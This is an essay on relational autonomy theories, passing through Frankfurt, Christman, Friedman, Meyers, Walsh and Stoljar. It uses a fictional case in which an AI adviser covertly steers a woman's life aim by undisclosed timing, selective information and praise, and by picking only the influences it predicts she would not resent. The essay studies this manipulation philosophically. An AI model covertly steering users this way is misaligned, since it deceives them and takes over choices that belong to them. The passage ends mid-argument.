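# Procedural and substantive theories of relational autonomy, applied to aims shaped by AI

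## What is relational autonomy, and what case are its theories asked to judge?

Autonomy is self-government, which means acting on motives, values and aims that are one's own. Relational autonomy is a group of theories, most of them by feminist philosophers, about what "one's own" can mean for people formed by their families, cultures and societies. These philosophers agree that people are socially formed, but disagree about what else must be true for an aim that came from others to be a person's own. They disagree most sharply over women who sincerely want a subordinate life.

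Philosophers usually distinguish autonomy from freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom is the ability to act without constraint and, on some accounts, with enough resources to make one's desires effective, while autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires themselves. A prisoner may know exactly what she wants but be unable to get it, while a hypnotist's subject may get everything she wants even though the hypnotist implanted her desires. Most accounts of autonomy therefore require both competence and authenticity. Competence covers rational thought, self-control and the absence of systematic self-deception. Many theorists test authenticity by whether the person can reflect on a desire and endorse it. Whether someone is autonomous matters because autonomy is the usual ground for objecting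 when others overrule her for her own good.

### Why feminists distrusted autonomy and then rebuilt it

Feminists first objected to a picture of autonomy that came from Immanuel Kant and, in the twentieth century, John Rawls. For Kant, an autonomous will gives itself the moral law, independently of the desires a person happens to have. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own social position, talents or idea of a good life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, the philosopher Natalie Stoljar (2024) describes the objection that this picture makes the self "atomistic", separated from the relationships in which real people live, and treats the self-made man as the ideal. If being a woman involves valuing relationships and being autonomous involves repudiating them, women lose the social and political advantages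 of being called autonomous.

A similar objection arose in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg had placed independent moral judgement at the top of his scale of development. Carol Gilligan replied in 1982 that the scale described how boys develop, since women's identity has as much to do with intimacy as with separation. Some critics went further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* quotes Sarah Hoagland, who called autonomy "a thoroughly noxious concept" because it leads people to see their connections with others as limits.

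Giving up the idea of autonomy had a drawback for feminists, however. Keller (1997) records the worry that an ethic of care, the moral outlook that grew out of Gilligan's work, might simply confirm women in the caretaking roles they already had. Veltman and Piper (2014) argue in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* that if resisting oppression includes living by one's own judgment, feminists need a concept of doing so. From the late 1980s, a number of feminists worked to repair the concept, arguing that its critics had confused autonomy with substantive independence, meaning a life of not relying on other people. A woman can govern herself while depending on others and valuing that dependence. Conversely, on Marilyn Friedman's account, someone brought up by a family and a society may autonomously choose to be a hermit. Self-government remained the core of the revised ideal, as Herr observes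 in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*.

Catriona Mackenzie and Stoljar (2000) gave the usual statement of the relational view, that people's identities are formed by social relationships and shaped by race, class, gender and ethnicity. Baumann (2008) points out that most recent theories of autonomy are relational in this broad sense, and that even those that ignore the social dimension are in principle compatible with it. Two theorists can therefore both accept the relational view and reach opposite conclusions about whether the same woman is autonomous.

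### Procedural, weak substantive and strong substantive theories

Suppose a man wants to become another man's slave. He has thought about it for years, nobody has threatened him, and he is glad that he wants it.

Under a **procedural** theory, also called content-neutral, whether a man's wish to become a slave is his own depends only on how he came to have it or how he now regards it. If he has reflected in the right way and endorses the wish, it is as much his own as a wish to become a dentist would be. A **weak substantive** theory adds a condition with some value built into it, most often self-respect or a sense of one's own worth. This condition doesn't rule out the wish, but it requires the man to think of himself as someone who matters, so a theorist of this kind will doubt his autonomy if he wants a master because he thinks he is worthless. **Strong substantive** theories directly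 restrict which preferences or values a person can hold autonomously. Under these theories, the wish to be enslaved is not autonomous, however long he has reflected and however well he thinks of himself.

Content-neutrality appeals to feminists because it imposes no particular way of life. A preference for marriage, religious observance or mutual dependence can be as autonomous as a preference for self-reliance, and a theorist can call a woman autonomous without also having to say that she chooses well. Critics reply that people who have absorbed an oppressive outlook may reflect competently on their preferences and still judge them by that outlook's standards.

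Theories do not always fit neatly into one of the three kinds. Diana Meyers defends a procedural theory on which autonomy is a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself. But she also holds that nobody can exercise those skills fully without self-respect, and Paul Benson has suggested that this gives her theory "weak normative substance". Susan Wolf requires normative competence, the capacity to recognise and apply the reasons that bear on one's choices, which for her includes telling right from wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies her theory as strong substantive. Yet requiring people to be able to recognise certain reasons does not obviously rule out any particular desire, and Stoljar puts such views in a separate category.

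### Social relations as causes and as constituents

A separate distinction is whether a theory treats social relations as causes of autonomy or as part of it. Stoljar, discussing the philosopher Joseph Raz, gives the example of women with only two feasible life plans, nun or wife. On a *causal* account, having so few options matters because of its effect on a woman's mind. It may stunt her imagination or her confidence in her own judgement, but if her powers of reflection are intact, she can still be fully autonomous. On a *constitutive* account like Raz's, autonomy includes having an adequate range of options, so a woman with only these two is not autonomous even if her thinking is faultless, just as someone without a spouse is not married, whatever their state of mind.

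Both procedural and substantive theories can be causal or constitutive. Procedural theories are typically causal, but Andrea Westlund defends a content-neutral theory that makes relations with other people part of the definition of autonomy, since it requires a person to be answerable to others for her commitments. Weak substantive theories may also be causal, since self-respect is a state of the person, even though other people can strengthen or weaken it. According to the feminist entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strong substantive theories that restrict the content of preferences are constitutive.

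### One preference or a whole life

Theorists also distinguish *local* autonomy, which belongs to a particular choice, desire or aim, from *global* autonomy, which belongs to a person or to her life over time. An addicted smoker may have global autonomy because she runs her life well, but lack local autonomy over smoking. A person can also have local autonomy without global autonomy. Meyers describes girls brought up to value marriage above a career or financial independence. They may be skilled at deciding what to do each day but have had little say in the overall plan of their lives.

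Marina Oshana takes autonomy to be global, a matter of having real power over the choices that direct one's life. On her view, slavery excludes autonomy even for a slave who approves of his condition. Someone who asks only about local autonomy, that is, whether the decision that led to his slavery was autonomous, may well answer differently without strictly contradicting her. When an adviser has given someone an aim, the first question is the local one of whether that aim is her own. Whether the life she goes on to lead will be autonomous is a further question.

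### The Deferential Wife

Theories of relational autonomy disagree most often about the submissive housewife, a character from Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and Self-Respect*, published in 1973 in an issue of the philosophy journal *The Monist* on women's liberation. Hill was writing about servility rather than relational autonomy, and asked whether it can be a vice in the way that arrogance is. He wrote that there seems to be something morally wrong with the submissive housewife, but that if she sacrifices only her own interests, it is hard to see what right anyone has to complain.

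His Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job, because she considers her own friendships insignificant by comparison. She does not do this in return for concessions on other matters. She tends not to form her own interests and ideals, and when she does, she ranks them below his. *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry, 2020) quotes the case at greater length and includes a detail that many retellings leave out. The wife readily agrees that women are the mental and physical equals of men, if not their superiors. But she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is happy and proud to do it well.

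Philosophers have to simplify the case of the deferential wife to make it a test of autonomy. Michael Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, stipulates that she faces no threat of violence or ruinous divorce and that deference is not merely the best of a bad set of options. He concedes that this is unrealistic, since most women who commit to unequal relationships probably do so because social norms have left them nothing better. But a woman who grudgingly serves in return for security is like someone handing her purse to a mugger, because her difficulty lies in her circumstances. The simplified case is needed to isolate a different difficulty, internalized oppression, which means accepting as true or binding the norms that subordinate one's own group.

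Once the case is simplified, philosophers disagree about whether the wife is autonomous. On Harry Frankfurt's procedural theory, a preference is autonomous when the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. The wife seems to meet this condition, since Westlund remarks that she seems entirely unambivalent. Uma Narayan would also count her choice as autonomous, as she would the choice of any normal adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and whom nobody literally coerces. Susan Babbitt objects that habitual servility has become the woman's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self. Stoljar denies that the wife is autonomous, on the grounds that false norms of womanhood motivate her, and links this judgement to what she calls the feminist intuition.

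Theorists disagree sharply about whether this woman is autonomous, even though they all stipulate the same psychology for her. Garnett traces the disagreement to a dilemma. If self-government means government *by the self*, she may be autonomous, because nothing prevents deference from being part of her deepest self. Human psychology allows almost any value to be part of it, and she learned deference as people learn their other values, from the same teachers. If a theorist instead drops the self and says that she lacks autonomy because her values are false, he must explain why governing oneself badly counts as not governing oneself, when countries often govern themselves badly and are still self-governing.

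Garnett's own solution is based on the relation between wife and husband. The wife treats her husband's wanting something, whatever it is, as a weighty reason in itself to do it, and this amounts to being under his rule. She may still have chosen that life autonomously, as a volunteer soldier autonomously chooses to live under orders. The proposal is attractive because it explains why both verdicts are tempting, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the choice itself was defective.

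A different argument appeals to respect. Friedman holds that if the two kinds of theory are otherwise about equally convincing, we should prefer the content-neutral one, because a demanding standard will lead people to regard more of their fellows as failures at personhood. Daventry replies that this can show a substantive theory to be mistaken only if we already know to whom it is disrespectful, and that we would have to know this before knowing what autonomy is. We also call people immoral or unfree without anyone objecting that the theory behind the judgement is disrespectful. Her reply seems right, but it only removes a reason for content-neutrality and gives no reason against it, so we still have to decide between the theories by looking at cases.

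### Ana and her adviser

The Deferential Wife lives by an oppressive norm, which she acquired through a long upbringing that she did not choose and could hardly have examined. Anyone who judges that she lacks autonomy may be responding to either the norm's content or the way she acquired it, which limits the case's value as evidence. The fictional case of Ana, constructed for this reference, separates the two.

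Ana is 45 and has lost her job to automation, but she has an income. For a year she consults an AI adviser about what to do with her life, and by the end she has a new aim. She holds it sincerely and, given what she knows, approves of it. The case has four versions, because the aim may be worthwhile or oppressive and the AI may bring it about openly or covertly.

| | Open means | Covert means |
|---|---|---|
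| **Worthwhile aim:** to restore a local wetland | The AI proposes the restoration, states its reasons and sets out the alternatives. | The AI produces the same desire by choosing its moments, selecting what Ana hears about and praising her steps towards the wetland. It discloses none of this. |
| **Oppressive aim:** to give up her plans and serve her brother's household, because that is a woman's place | The AI proposes the household, states its reasons, including the one about a woman's place, and sets out the alternatives. | The AI produces the same desire by the same undisclosed timing, selection and praise. |

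In all four versions, the AI is trying to help Ana live a good life, though in the oppressive versions it is wrong about what that would be. Its good intentions are the same throughout so that malice can't explain a difference between two verdicts. Ana's income serves the same purpose as Garnett's stipulations, since it means she doesn't depend on her brother for housing. She is also old enough to already have a character and plans of her own, unlike a small child acquiring her first values.

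The words "because that is a woman's place" are essential to the oppressive aim. A woman might instead move in with her brother because he is ill and she loves him. Garnett argues that putting another person's interests far above one's own is devotion, which need not reduce autonomy. Taking advice also doesn't by itself settle whether a person is autonomous. Garnett points out that a patient who follows her doctor is relying on the doctor's judgement of what is good for her. If she learned that the doctor secretly wished her harm and had prescribed accordingly, she would want the medicine the doctor judged best for her, not the one the doctor wanted her to take.

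Ana's case has four versions so that the content of her aim and the method of instilling it can be varied separately. Comparing the Deferential Wife with a single Ana, whom a benign machine has openly advised to restore a wetland, would change both at once. Most people would probably find Ana more autonomous, but a procedural theorist would credit the open method and a strong substantive theorist the harmless content, and neither could refute the other. With four versions, a verdict that changes between the open wetland and the open household cannot be due to the method, and one that changes between the open wetland and the covert wetland cannot be due to the content. The remaining comparisons show whether the two factors interact, for instance whether covert means matter more when the aim is bad.

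The separation is incomplete because the quality of the reasons changes along with the aim. An adviser who openly recommends the household has to give reasons for it, and one of them is a false claim about women, whereas the reasons for the wetland can all be true. A theorist who cares about true beliefs may therefore object to the open household case because of the false claim rather than because of what Ana wants. The comparison does not depend on whether real AI systems behave like Ana's adviser, which is an empirical question.

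## How do content-neutral theories decide whether an aim is one's own?

A content-neutral theorist can consider how a person regards her aim now, or how she came to have it. Harry Frankfurt, whose theory has been among the most influential, considered only the person's present attitude. Thought experiments about hypnosis and brainwashing convinced other philosophers that an aim's history matters too, and they have since tried to say which histories are acceptable without judging the aims themselves.

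### Identifying with a desire

Frankfurt's theory starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't want one. Frankfurt uses the term *second-order volition* for a person's wish that a particular desire be the one that moves her to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that a person acts autonomously when she has such a volition about the desire she acts on and identifies with that desire wholeheartedly. A smoker passes this test if she is glad of her craving, but not if she lights up while wishing it had no hold on her.

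The word "identify" is ambiguous, however. It could mean admitting that a desire is part of oneself, but then the reluctant smoker identifies with her craving too, and the test is too easy to pass. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too hard, because people have many traits that are authentically theirs and that they don't much like. The test may also lead to a regress. The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving is only another desire, and if someone manipulated her into having it, it is no more her own than the craving is. Checking it against a still higher wish raises the same question about that wish.

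Frankfurt answered that a "decisive" commitment ends the series. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman (1991) considered taking "decisive" to mean that there are objectively good reasons to identify with the desire, whatever the person herself knows or wants. He rejected this because it would separate autonomy from the decisions and judgments real people make.

Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, kept identification as the core of autonomy but placed constraints on the process of identification. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, describes the two resulting conditions. *Authenticity* means that the person identifies with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. *Procedural independence* means that nothing has influenced her in ways that, in Dworkin's words, "make the process of identification in some way alien to the individual".

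Someone can have procedural independence without substantive independence. A nun under a vow of obedience lets her superiors decide how she spends her days. She still has procedural independence if she took the vow with a clear head after thinking about other lives, but not if the convent drugged her until she wanted to take it.

The word "alien" in Dworkin's condition nearly restates what the condition needed to explain. A theorist needs a way to distinguish influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it, such as a good education. Vice argues that a person can meet both conditions and still fall short of autonomy, and Dworkin later revised parts of the account.

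### The hypnotist objection

Suppose a hypnotist gives a woman both a desire and the wholehearted approval of it that Frankfurt requires. She passes Frankfurt's test, although she seems to be carrying out the hypnotist's plan rather than her own.

Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, describes a version with "psychological twins". Two people have the same beliefs, values and powers of self-control. One developed these in the ordinary way, while a team of brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. The natural judgement is that only the first twin's values are her own. But the twins' present minds are the same, so a theorist who looks only at the present has no basis for that judgement.

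Frankfurt appears to have accepted this consequence, at least for free action and moral responsibility, and to have denied any difference between the twins. David Shoemaker looked instead for a difference in their present minds, and suggested that the brainwashed twin could not critically examine what the brainwashers had implanted. Weimer replies that brainwashing can work without disabling the victim's ability to reflect. The brainwashers can make the new values so central to her identity that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom thinks to judge the values themselves. Other philosophers require a person's desires, standards and principles to form an integrated whole. Christman objects that brainwashers could produce this too, and could even manipulate an entire life coherently.

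If history counts, the twins are easy to tell apart, but it is harder to say what is wrong with the second twin's history, since outside influences shape everybody's values. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, holds that authentic values are those whose causal history is free of coercion and manipulation. A theorist who takes this approach must define manipulation without simply calling it influence that destroys autonomy. Christman needs no list of forbidden influences, because he makes authenticity depend on the person's own attitude to her history.

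### Christman's test of 1991

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions under which Christman originally held that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire:

- She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it (*no resistance*).
- Her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection (*uninhibited reflection*).
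- The self-reflection involved is minimally rational and involves no self-deception (*minimal rationality*).

Minimal rationality is a low standard. Christman requires that a person's beliefs contain no manifest contradictions and that her preferences be transitive, so that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. Someone can meet this standard while holding many false beliefs.

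Christman also argues for letting the person's attitude decide. He can imagine, for any process a critic says destroys autonomy, someone who in a strange enough situation would autonomously want her choices to be formed that way. A more ordinary example is a woman who pays a hypnotist to cure her fear of flying. She has chosen unusual means to something she wants, and it would be odd to say that her new calm on aeroplanes is not her own.

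Mele objected that a good history is not enough. Weimer retells Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful thought, makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous and that she ought to get rid of her desire for heroin, but she can't. Alice developed the desire autonomously, but she no longer governs herself in continuing to have it. Mele therefore added that a person autonomously possesses a desire only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to do so.

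In his reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) acknowledged two further problems. What a person would have done in a hypothetical situation may depend on accidents that have nothing to do with her autonomy. She may also judge a trait differently from how she judges the process by which she acquired it. Christman wrote that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the crotchety old teacher who taught him.

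### The test of non-alienation

Christman's later test, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, accommodates the pianist. He holds that a person is autonomous with respect to a trait if she would not feel deeply alienated from it if she reflected on it in light of its history. Being alienated from a trait means feeling constrained by it, as if by an external force, and wanting to reject it, change it and resist its effects. This requirement is weaker than Frankfurt's, because someone can accept a trait with regret or irony without being alienated from it.

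For Christman, the test is a person's attitude to a trait, given its history. His example is a revolutionary who is devoted only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. Someone with a strict upbringing, by contrast, may think that his parents were too restrictive and still be content with how he turned out.

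Christman adds two conditions. An autonomous person must be able to change the traits that alienate her, which rules out an addict who sees clearly what is wrong with his life but can do nothing about it. The imagined reflection must also be free of factors that prevent normal self-awareness and guarantee a particular result. His examples are torture, intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that severely limits the chances to ask questions.

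Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes Christman's fuller 2009 formulation, in which the person reflects critically "over a variety of conditions" and in light of an adequately described history. Quante thinks the test is still too weak. If only deep alienation counts against autonomy, the test excludes people whom a trait leaves divided and barely able to function, but it hardly applies to the many more people who merely disapprove of something in themselves.

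He also asks whose standards govern the imagined reflection. The influences under examination may have shaped the person's own standards, but if the test uses general assumptions about what people would accept, it no longer depends on this particular person and her life. Weimer uses his example of the twins to develop the first worry. Because a person's present mind determines how she would react, he suspects that Christman's later test cannot properly distinguish the brainwashed twin from the other.

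### Friedman's endorsement and Meyers's skills

The two procedural theories best known among feminists rely on a person's actual reflection rather than hypothetical reflection. Marilyn Friedman holds that a person is autonomous when she acts on wants that she has "self-reflectively endorsed". According to the feminist entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reflection need not be conscious or deliberate and can involve emotions. But it must be free of interference such as manipulation and deception.

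Friedman applies the theory to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Coercive conditions make her choice less likely to reflect what she really cares about, but it may still do so. If it does, her choice is autonomous, even if she knows that staying will reduce her autonomy later, because she may care more about other things.

Here Friedman introduces a threshold. The woman's choice is above it, so it counts as autonomous, but she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Friedman is therefore neutral about content when deciding *whether* a choice is autonomous, but not when deciding *how* autonomous it is.

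In Meyers's view, the authentic self is whatever set of attributes develops as a person uses the skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. The skills do not uncover a finished true self. Upbringing can damage them unevenly. Meyers thinks that Western girls tend to learn an emotional receptiveness that helps with self-discovery but somewhat hinders self-definition and self-direction, and that boys tend to have the opposite difficulty.

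Meyers admits that a well-integrated self may still need "drastic overhaul", and she proposes education that exercises autonomy skills as the remedy. In communities that practise female genital cutting, one programme invited women to imagine the lives of women in other cultures who share their religion. Another asked them to empathise with women who had become infected and with families whose daughters had died. Meyers does not require a participant to give up the practice to count as autonomous. Some women conclude that cultural cohesion, or marriage and children, matter more to them than bodily integrity, and Meyers thinks we lack the consensus needed to say that such women never choose autonomously.

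### The case for leaving content out

Cases like these are also the main reason for content-neutrality. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that seclusion limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and social standing it signifies. A theorist who says no woman could autonomously accept this arrangement has to explain away the women's clear account of its drawbacks and benefits. She could accept that account and still campaign against the arrangement if she held a content-neutral theory.

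Content-neutrality also keeps self-rule separate from what the literature calls right-rule, or living as one ought to live. A man who spends his inheritance on a hopeless restaurant may be making a mistake, but the aim can still be his own, which would be impossible if an aim had to be good to be his. Defenders of substantive theories reply that their theories exclude only certain aims, such as servitude, and not every foolish one. They still have to answer Garnett's point that people, like countries, can govern themselves badly.

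The remaining argument is about paternalism, or overruling people for their own good. Calling a competent adult's choice non-autonomous weakens her protection against it. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, cites Marina Oshana, who accepts that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes necessary to preserve a competent person's autonomy when her own conduct threatens it. The risk of paternalism is a reason for caution more than a proof that content is irrelevant, since someone could deny that a choice is autonomous and still have other reasons not to interfere.

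### Ana's four aims under Christman's test

When the AI openly proposes the wetland, Ana sees her desire develop. She hears the reasons, looks at the alternatives and does not resist, so she meets the no-resistance condition. Nothing in the proposal inhibits her reflection, and the case involves no contradictory beliefs or self-deception on her part, so the aim is her own.

The same steps lead to the same verdict in the open household. Ana hears that serving her brother is a woman's place, thinks about it and accepts it. The claim is false, but minimal rationality rules out only contradictions, so her error doesn't count against her. Christman's later account also makes access to minimally accurate information a requirement of competence. A critic might argue that Ana fails this requirement, but she had access to the alternatives and was persuaded anyway. The critic might also say that years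 of hearing the same norm had already inhibited her reflection. This would be true of some women, but then their upbringing would count against them rather than the household, and the case gives Ana no such upbringing. Stoljar's feminist intuition is an objection to exactly this result.

In the covert versions, Ana could not attend to how her desire was developing, because the AI disclosed nothing about its timing, selection and praise. The verdict therefore depends on how she would have reacted if she had known. The case does not settle this, because it describes what the AI did but not what Ana is like. Suppose the same adviser spends an identical year with another woman, Bea, who also ends up wanting to restore the wetland. If they learned what it had done, one of them might shrug and say good teachers do the same, while the other might feel it had managed her like a child.

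| Reaction on learning the method | Test of 1991 | Test of non-alienation |
|---|---|---|
| She minds neither the method nor the aim. | Her own | Her own |
| She resents the method and would have resisted it, but keeps the aim. | Not her own | Her own |
| She resents the method, would have resisted it and disowns the aim. | Not her own | Not her own |

The woman in the middle row is in the same position as Christman's pianist. The later test is easier for her to pass, partly because the imagined reflection happens later. Under Christman's 1991 test, what matters is how she would have responded while the desire was forming, before she had any attachment to the wetland. Under the later test, she judges the wetland when she already loves it, and the adviser produced that love.

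The table is the same for both aims, so content makes no difference in itself. If Ana were angrier about being covertly steered towards her brother's kitchen than towards a marsh, the verdicts would differ, but because of her anger. A woman with other tastes might be angrier about the marsh.

Ana and Bea can therefore get different verdicts although the adviser treated them identically. Christman could defend this, since people differ in what they are willing to have done to them, and self-government ought to be government by the person's own standards. But the verdict depends, uncomfortably, on a reaction that neither woman ever had. Both are living contentedly with an aim that someone else chose for them, and they differ only in how they would answer a question no one has asked them.

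### An adviser that predicts approval

The following difficulty is this reference's own inference, and none of the philosophers discussed here states it in this form. Suppose the adviser can predict how Ana would react to learning of any influence it might use. It predicts that she would resent flattery or an invented fact, but would not resent good timing and would forgive a one-sided reading list. Before acting, it discards every influence she would resent and uses the rest.

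Ana then passes both of Christman's tests by design. Her willingness to accept an aim's history would ordinarily be some evidence that the aim suits her, but here it is mainly evidence that the adviser predicts well. The adviser could also use this method equally well for the household or the wetland. If enough influences are available, there may be some she would accept that lead to either aim. The adviser would then choose her aim, and her own attitudes would determine only which influences led her to it.

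The condition of uninhibited reflection blocks one way of doing this. An adviser could spend the first months making Ana more relaxed about being steered, so that she would later approve of the steering. Christman criticised a similar theory of Robert Young's, arguing that conditioning could be strong enough to keep a person identifying with her desires even after she learned their source. Tampering with Ana's standards to guarantee her approval likewise looks like a distorting factor, though it is much gentler than the torture and drugs on Christman's list.

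But the adviser that only selects its influences doesn't change Ana's standards. If she reflected, she would do so calmly, with all her faculties, and would approve. Nothing would interfere with her reflection, and interference is what the condition concerns. Her approval is predictable, but her sister could probably have predicted it too. If predictability counted as distortion, nobody with a steady character could reflect freely.

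Christman's 2009 formulation gives him a better defence, because it requires an adequately described history. An adequate description would include the fact that the adviser chose these influences *because* Ana would not mind them, and Ana might mind that a great deal. The adviser would then have to find influences that she would accept even knowing how it had picked them. Someone who hates being managed may accept none, in which case the test protects her. The test does not protect a trusting person who would accept even this method of selection, although she is probably the easiest to steer.

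A defender of the test could accept this result and say that an adviser is being considerate when it avoids everything Ana would object to if she were fully informed. That seems a reasonable answer to a complaint about how the adviser treats her. It is less convincing as an answer to whose aim it is, because the adviser could have met the same standard while giving her the opposite aim.

### Walsh's test over time

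The adviser can exploit Christman's tests because, in the covert cases, Ana can pass without ever having reflected on how her aim came about. Walsh offers a procedural theory that relies less on imagined approval. She keeps the competence condition but replaces non-alienation with what Andrea Westlund calls *dialogical reflection*, the ability to engage, at some level, with perspectives other than one's own. Walsh assesses both conditions when people acquire a preference, while they maintain it and as they carry it into the future.

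Walsh gives the example of a young woman who chooses to study nursing. When she chooses, she is competent, has considered other subjects and is comfortable with the pressures on her, so she would pass a test of non-alienation. Earlier, her family had applauded her for helping with a sick sibling, her guidance counsellor had recommended nursing, and she had seen that most nurses were women. These influences all favoured nursing, and they came when she was less able to weigh them. Walsh concludes that this history reduces the student's autonomy but does not eliminate it. The student may also gain autonomy later if she drifts into nursing and then comes to prefer it to the alternatives.

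Walsh also thinks non-alienation requires too much coherence. A devoted mother with a demanding career may resent having to juggle the two, yet her choices may be no less her own. Another woman may treasure her own arranged marriage but refuse to arrange one for her daughter. Walsh interprets the refusal as alienation from the coercion that began the marriage, but still counts the woman's present commitment to her husband as autonomous.

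For Ana, this shifts the focus from how she would react to what she was able to consider. In the covert versions, the AI selected what she heard about and all its praise encouraged her in one direction, much like the influences on the nursing student. That makes her less autonomous when she acquires the aim, even if the adviser chooses influences she wouldn't resent. Walsh would find it harder to fault an AI that used only timing and praise, without selecting information, because Ana could have engaged with other perspectives throughout.

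How Ana responds to later objections also matters. If a neighbour tells her that the wetland will flood his field and she can take the objection seriously and answer it, the aim becomes more her own. According to Walsh, a person does not show a capacity for self-management if her justifications always fall back on someone else's conclusions, religious dogma or social pressure. Ana would fail this test if she could only repeat that the adviser had recommended the wetland, or that a woman's place is in the household. The household aim is harder to defend without falling back on social pressure, because a social norm is part of the aim itself. But a woman who could discuss the norm, hear out its critics and still choose to live by it would pass, so the theory remains content-neutral.

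Walsh concedes that such assessments are "messy" and do not show clearly how autonomous a particular choice is. She sets the threshold at the capacity to perceive options where they exist and to connect them to one's own life, values or goals. If Ana was covertly influenced but still has that capacity, she could be above the threshold for either aim, though less autonomous than if the adviser had set out the alternatives.

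## Why did Natalie Stoljar conclude that content-neutral theories fail?

Natalie Stoljar rejected content-neutral theories because they all allow, in principle, that a woman could reflect well on an oppressive norm and still accept it autonomously. Her 2000 chapter *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition*, in the collection on relational autonomy she edited with Catriona Mackenzie, takes its title from the intuition that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". She tested this intuition on interviews with real women rather than on a hypothetical case.

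### Luker's interviews

The interviews come from *Taking Chances*, a 1970s book by the sociologist Kristin Luker. Luker wanted to know why women who could easily get contraception had unwanted pregnancies and then abortions. Her subjects came from an abortion clinic. An appendix in the electronic edition (Perlego, 2023) covers their backgrounds and medical histories. Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, reports that the women did not lack knowledge, skill or access. Luker set out to show that their apparently irrational behavior was rational.

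Spies, Campo and Losch describe Luker's four-step model of the decision in *Revisiting a contraceptive risk-taking model*. A woman weighs the disadvantages and benefits of using contraception, then those of being pregnant. She estimates how likely she is to conceive, and how easily she could end a pregnancy if she did. She may sensibly risk going without contraception if she finds it embarrassing to ask for, thinks a pregnancy might lead her boyfriend to propose, doubts that she will conceive and knows where to get an abortion. If this turns out badly, she will regret the result, but that doesn't show that she reasoned badly.

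Some of these costs and benefits depended on what the women thought about womanhood. In the interviews they voiced norms such as these:

- Women should not have active sex lives, and sex before marriage is wrong.
- A woman who plans for sex or initiates it behaves improperly.
- Having children makes someone a worthier woman.
- It is normal to bargain for marriage by showing a man or his family that one is fertile.
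- Only women who can bear children are worth marrying.

For Luker, the norms helped make the women's decisions understandable. Stoljar used the same material to ask whether decisions made on these grounds were the women's own.

### The argument in steps

As Lee presents it, Stoljar's argument can be set out like this:

1. Preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous.
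2. Such norms influenced Luker's subjects when they took the risk of pregnancy.
3. So their preference for taking the risk was not autonomous.
4. The women nevertheless met the conditions that content-neutral theorists place on autonomy.
5. So content-neutral theories imply that the preference was autonomous.
6. So content-neutral theories are wrong about these women, and their conditions are not sufficient for autonomy.
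7. The best explanation of what the women lacked is that they had internalized a false norm and could not see that it was false.
8. So autonomy requires normative competence, which includes being able to assess such norms.

Someone could accept the argument as far as step 6 and then explain the women's lack of autonomy differently, as Stoljar herself later did.

The intuition in step 1 is about the norm behind a preference, rather than what the preference is for. The wish to have sex without contraception is not oppressive in itself. One woman may have it because she thinks her fertility is what makes her worth marrying, and another because the pill gives her headaches. The intuition applies only to the first woman's preference. It still conflicts with content-neutrality, because we have to know the content of a norm to tell whether its influence makes a preference non-autonomous.

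The word "influenced" is too broad, however. A norm of femininity influences the preferences of a woman who spends her weekends campaigning against it, since without the norm she would have stayed at home. Stoljar's wording was better in her 2014 chapter for Veltman and Piper's collection, where she wrote that many feminists think an agent's autonomy "is called into question" when false and oppressive norms *motivate* her. This wording excludes the campaigner. It is also more cautious, because we can question whether someone is autonomous and then decide that she is. Stoljar added that her original claim had been that we need a substantive theory to explain the intuition *if* we accept it.

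Many feminists don't accept the intuition. Paul Benson, writing in the same collection, recalls the hope that shared feminist convictions would settle what autonomy is, and cites Stoljar's appeal to the intuition as a sign of that hope. He reports that the rival camps' positions have since hardened. Uma Narayan or Marilyn Friedman could reverse the argument and reason that Luker's subjects met every plausible condition of autonomy, so they were autonomous and the intuition is false. Stoljar's argument is therefore more useful for showing content-neutral theorists what they are committed to than for refuting them. To go further, she has to make it plausible that the women really lacked something autonomy requires.

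### The five procedural tests

Lee lists five procedural conditions that Stoljar applied to Luker's subjects, and accepts her conclusion that the subjects meet all five. Reasons for this conclusion are easy to give, though some are stronger than others.

The first, *counterfactual non-resistance*, is Christman's no-resistance condition of 1991. A woman who believes that motherhood makes women worthier will probably think her mother was right to teach her so, and will therefore meet this condition. The women also seem to have had *self-knowledge*, at least about their motives. Someone who tells an interviewer that she left things to chance because decent women don't plan for sex understands why she acted, even if she is mistaken about decency.

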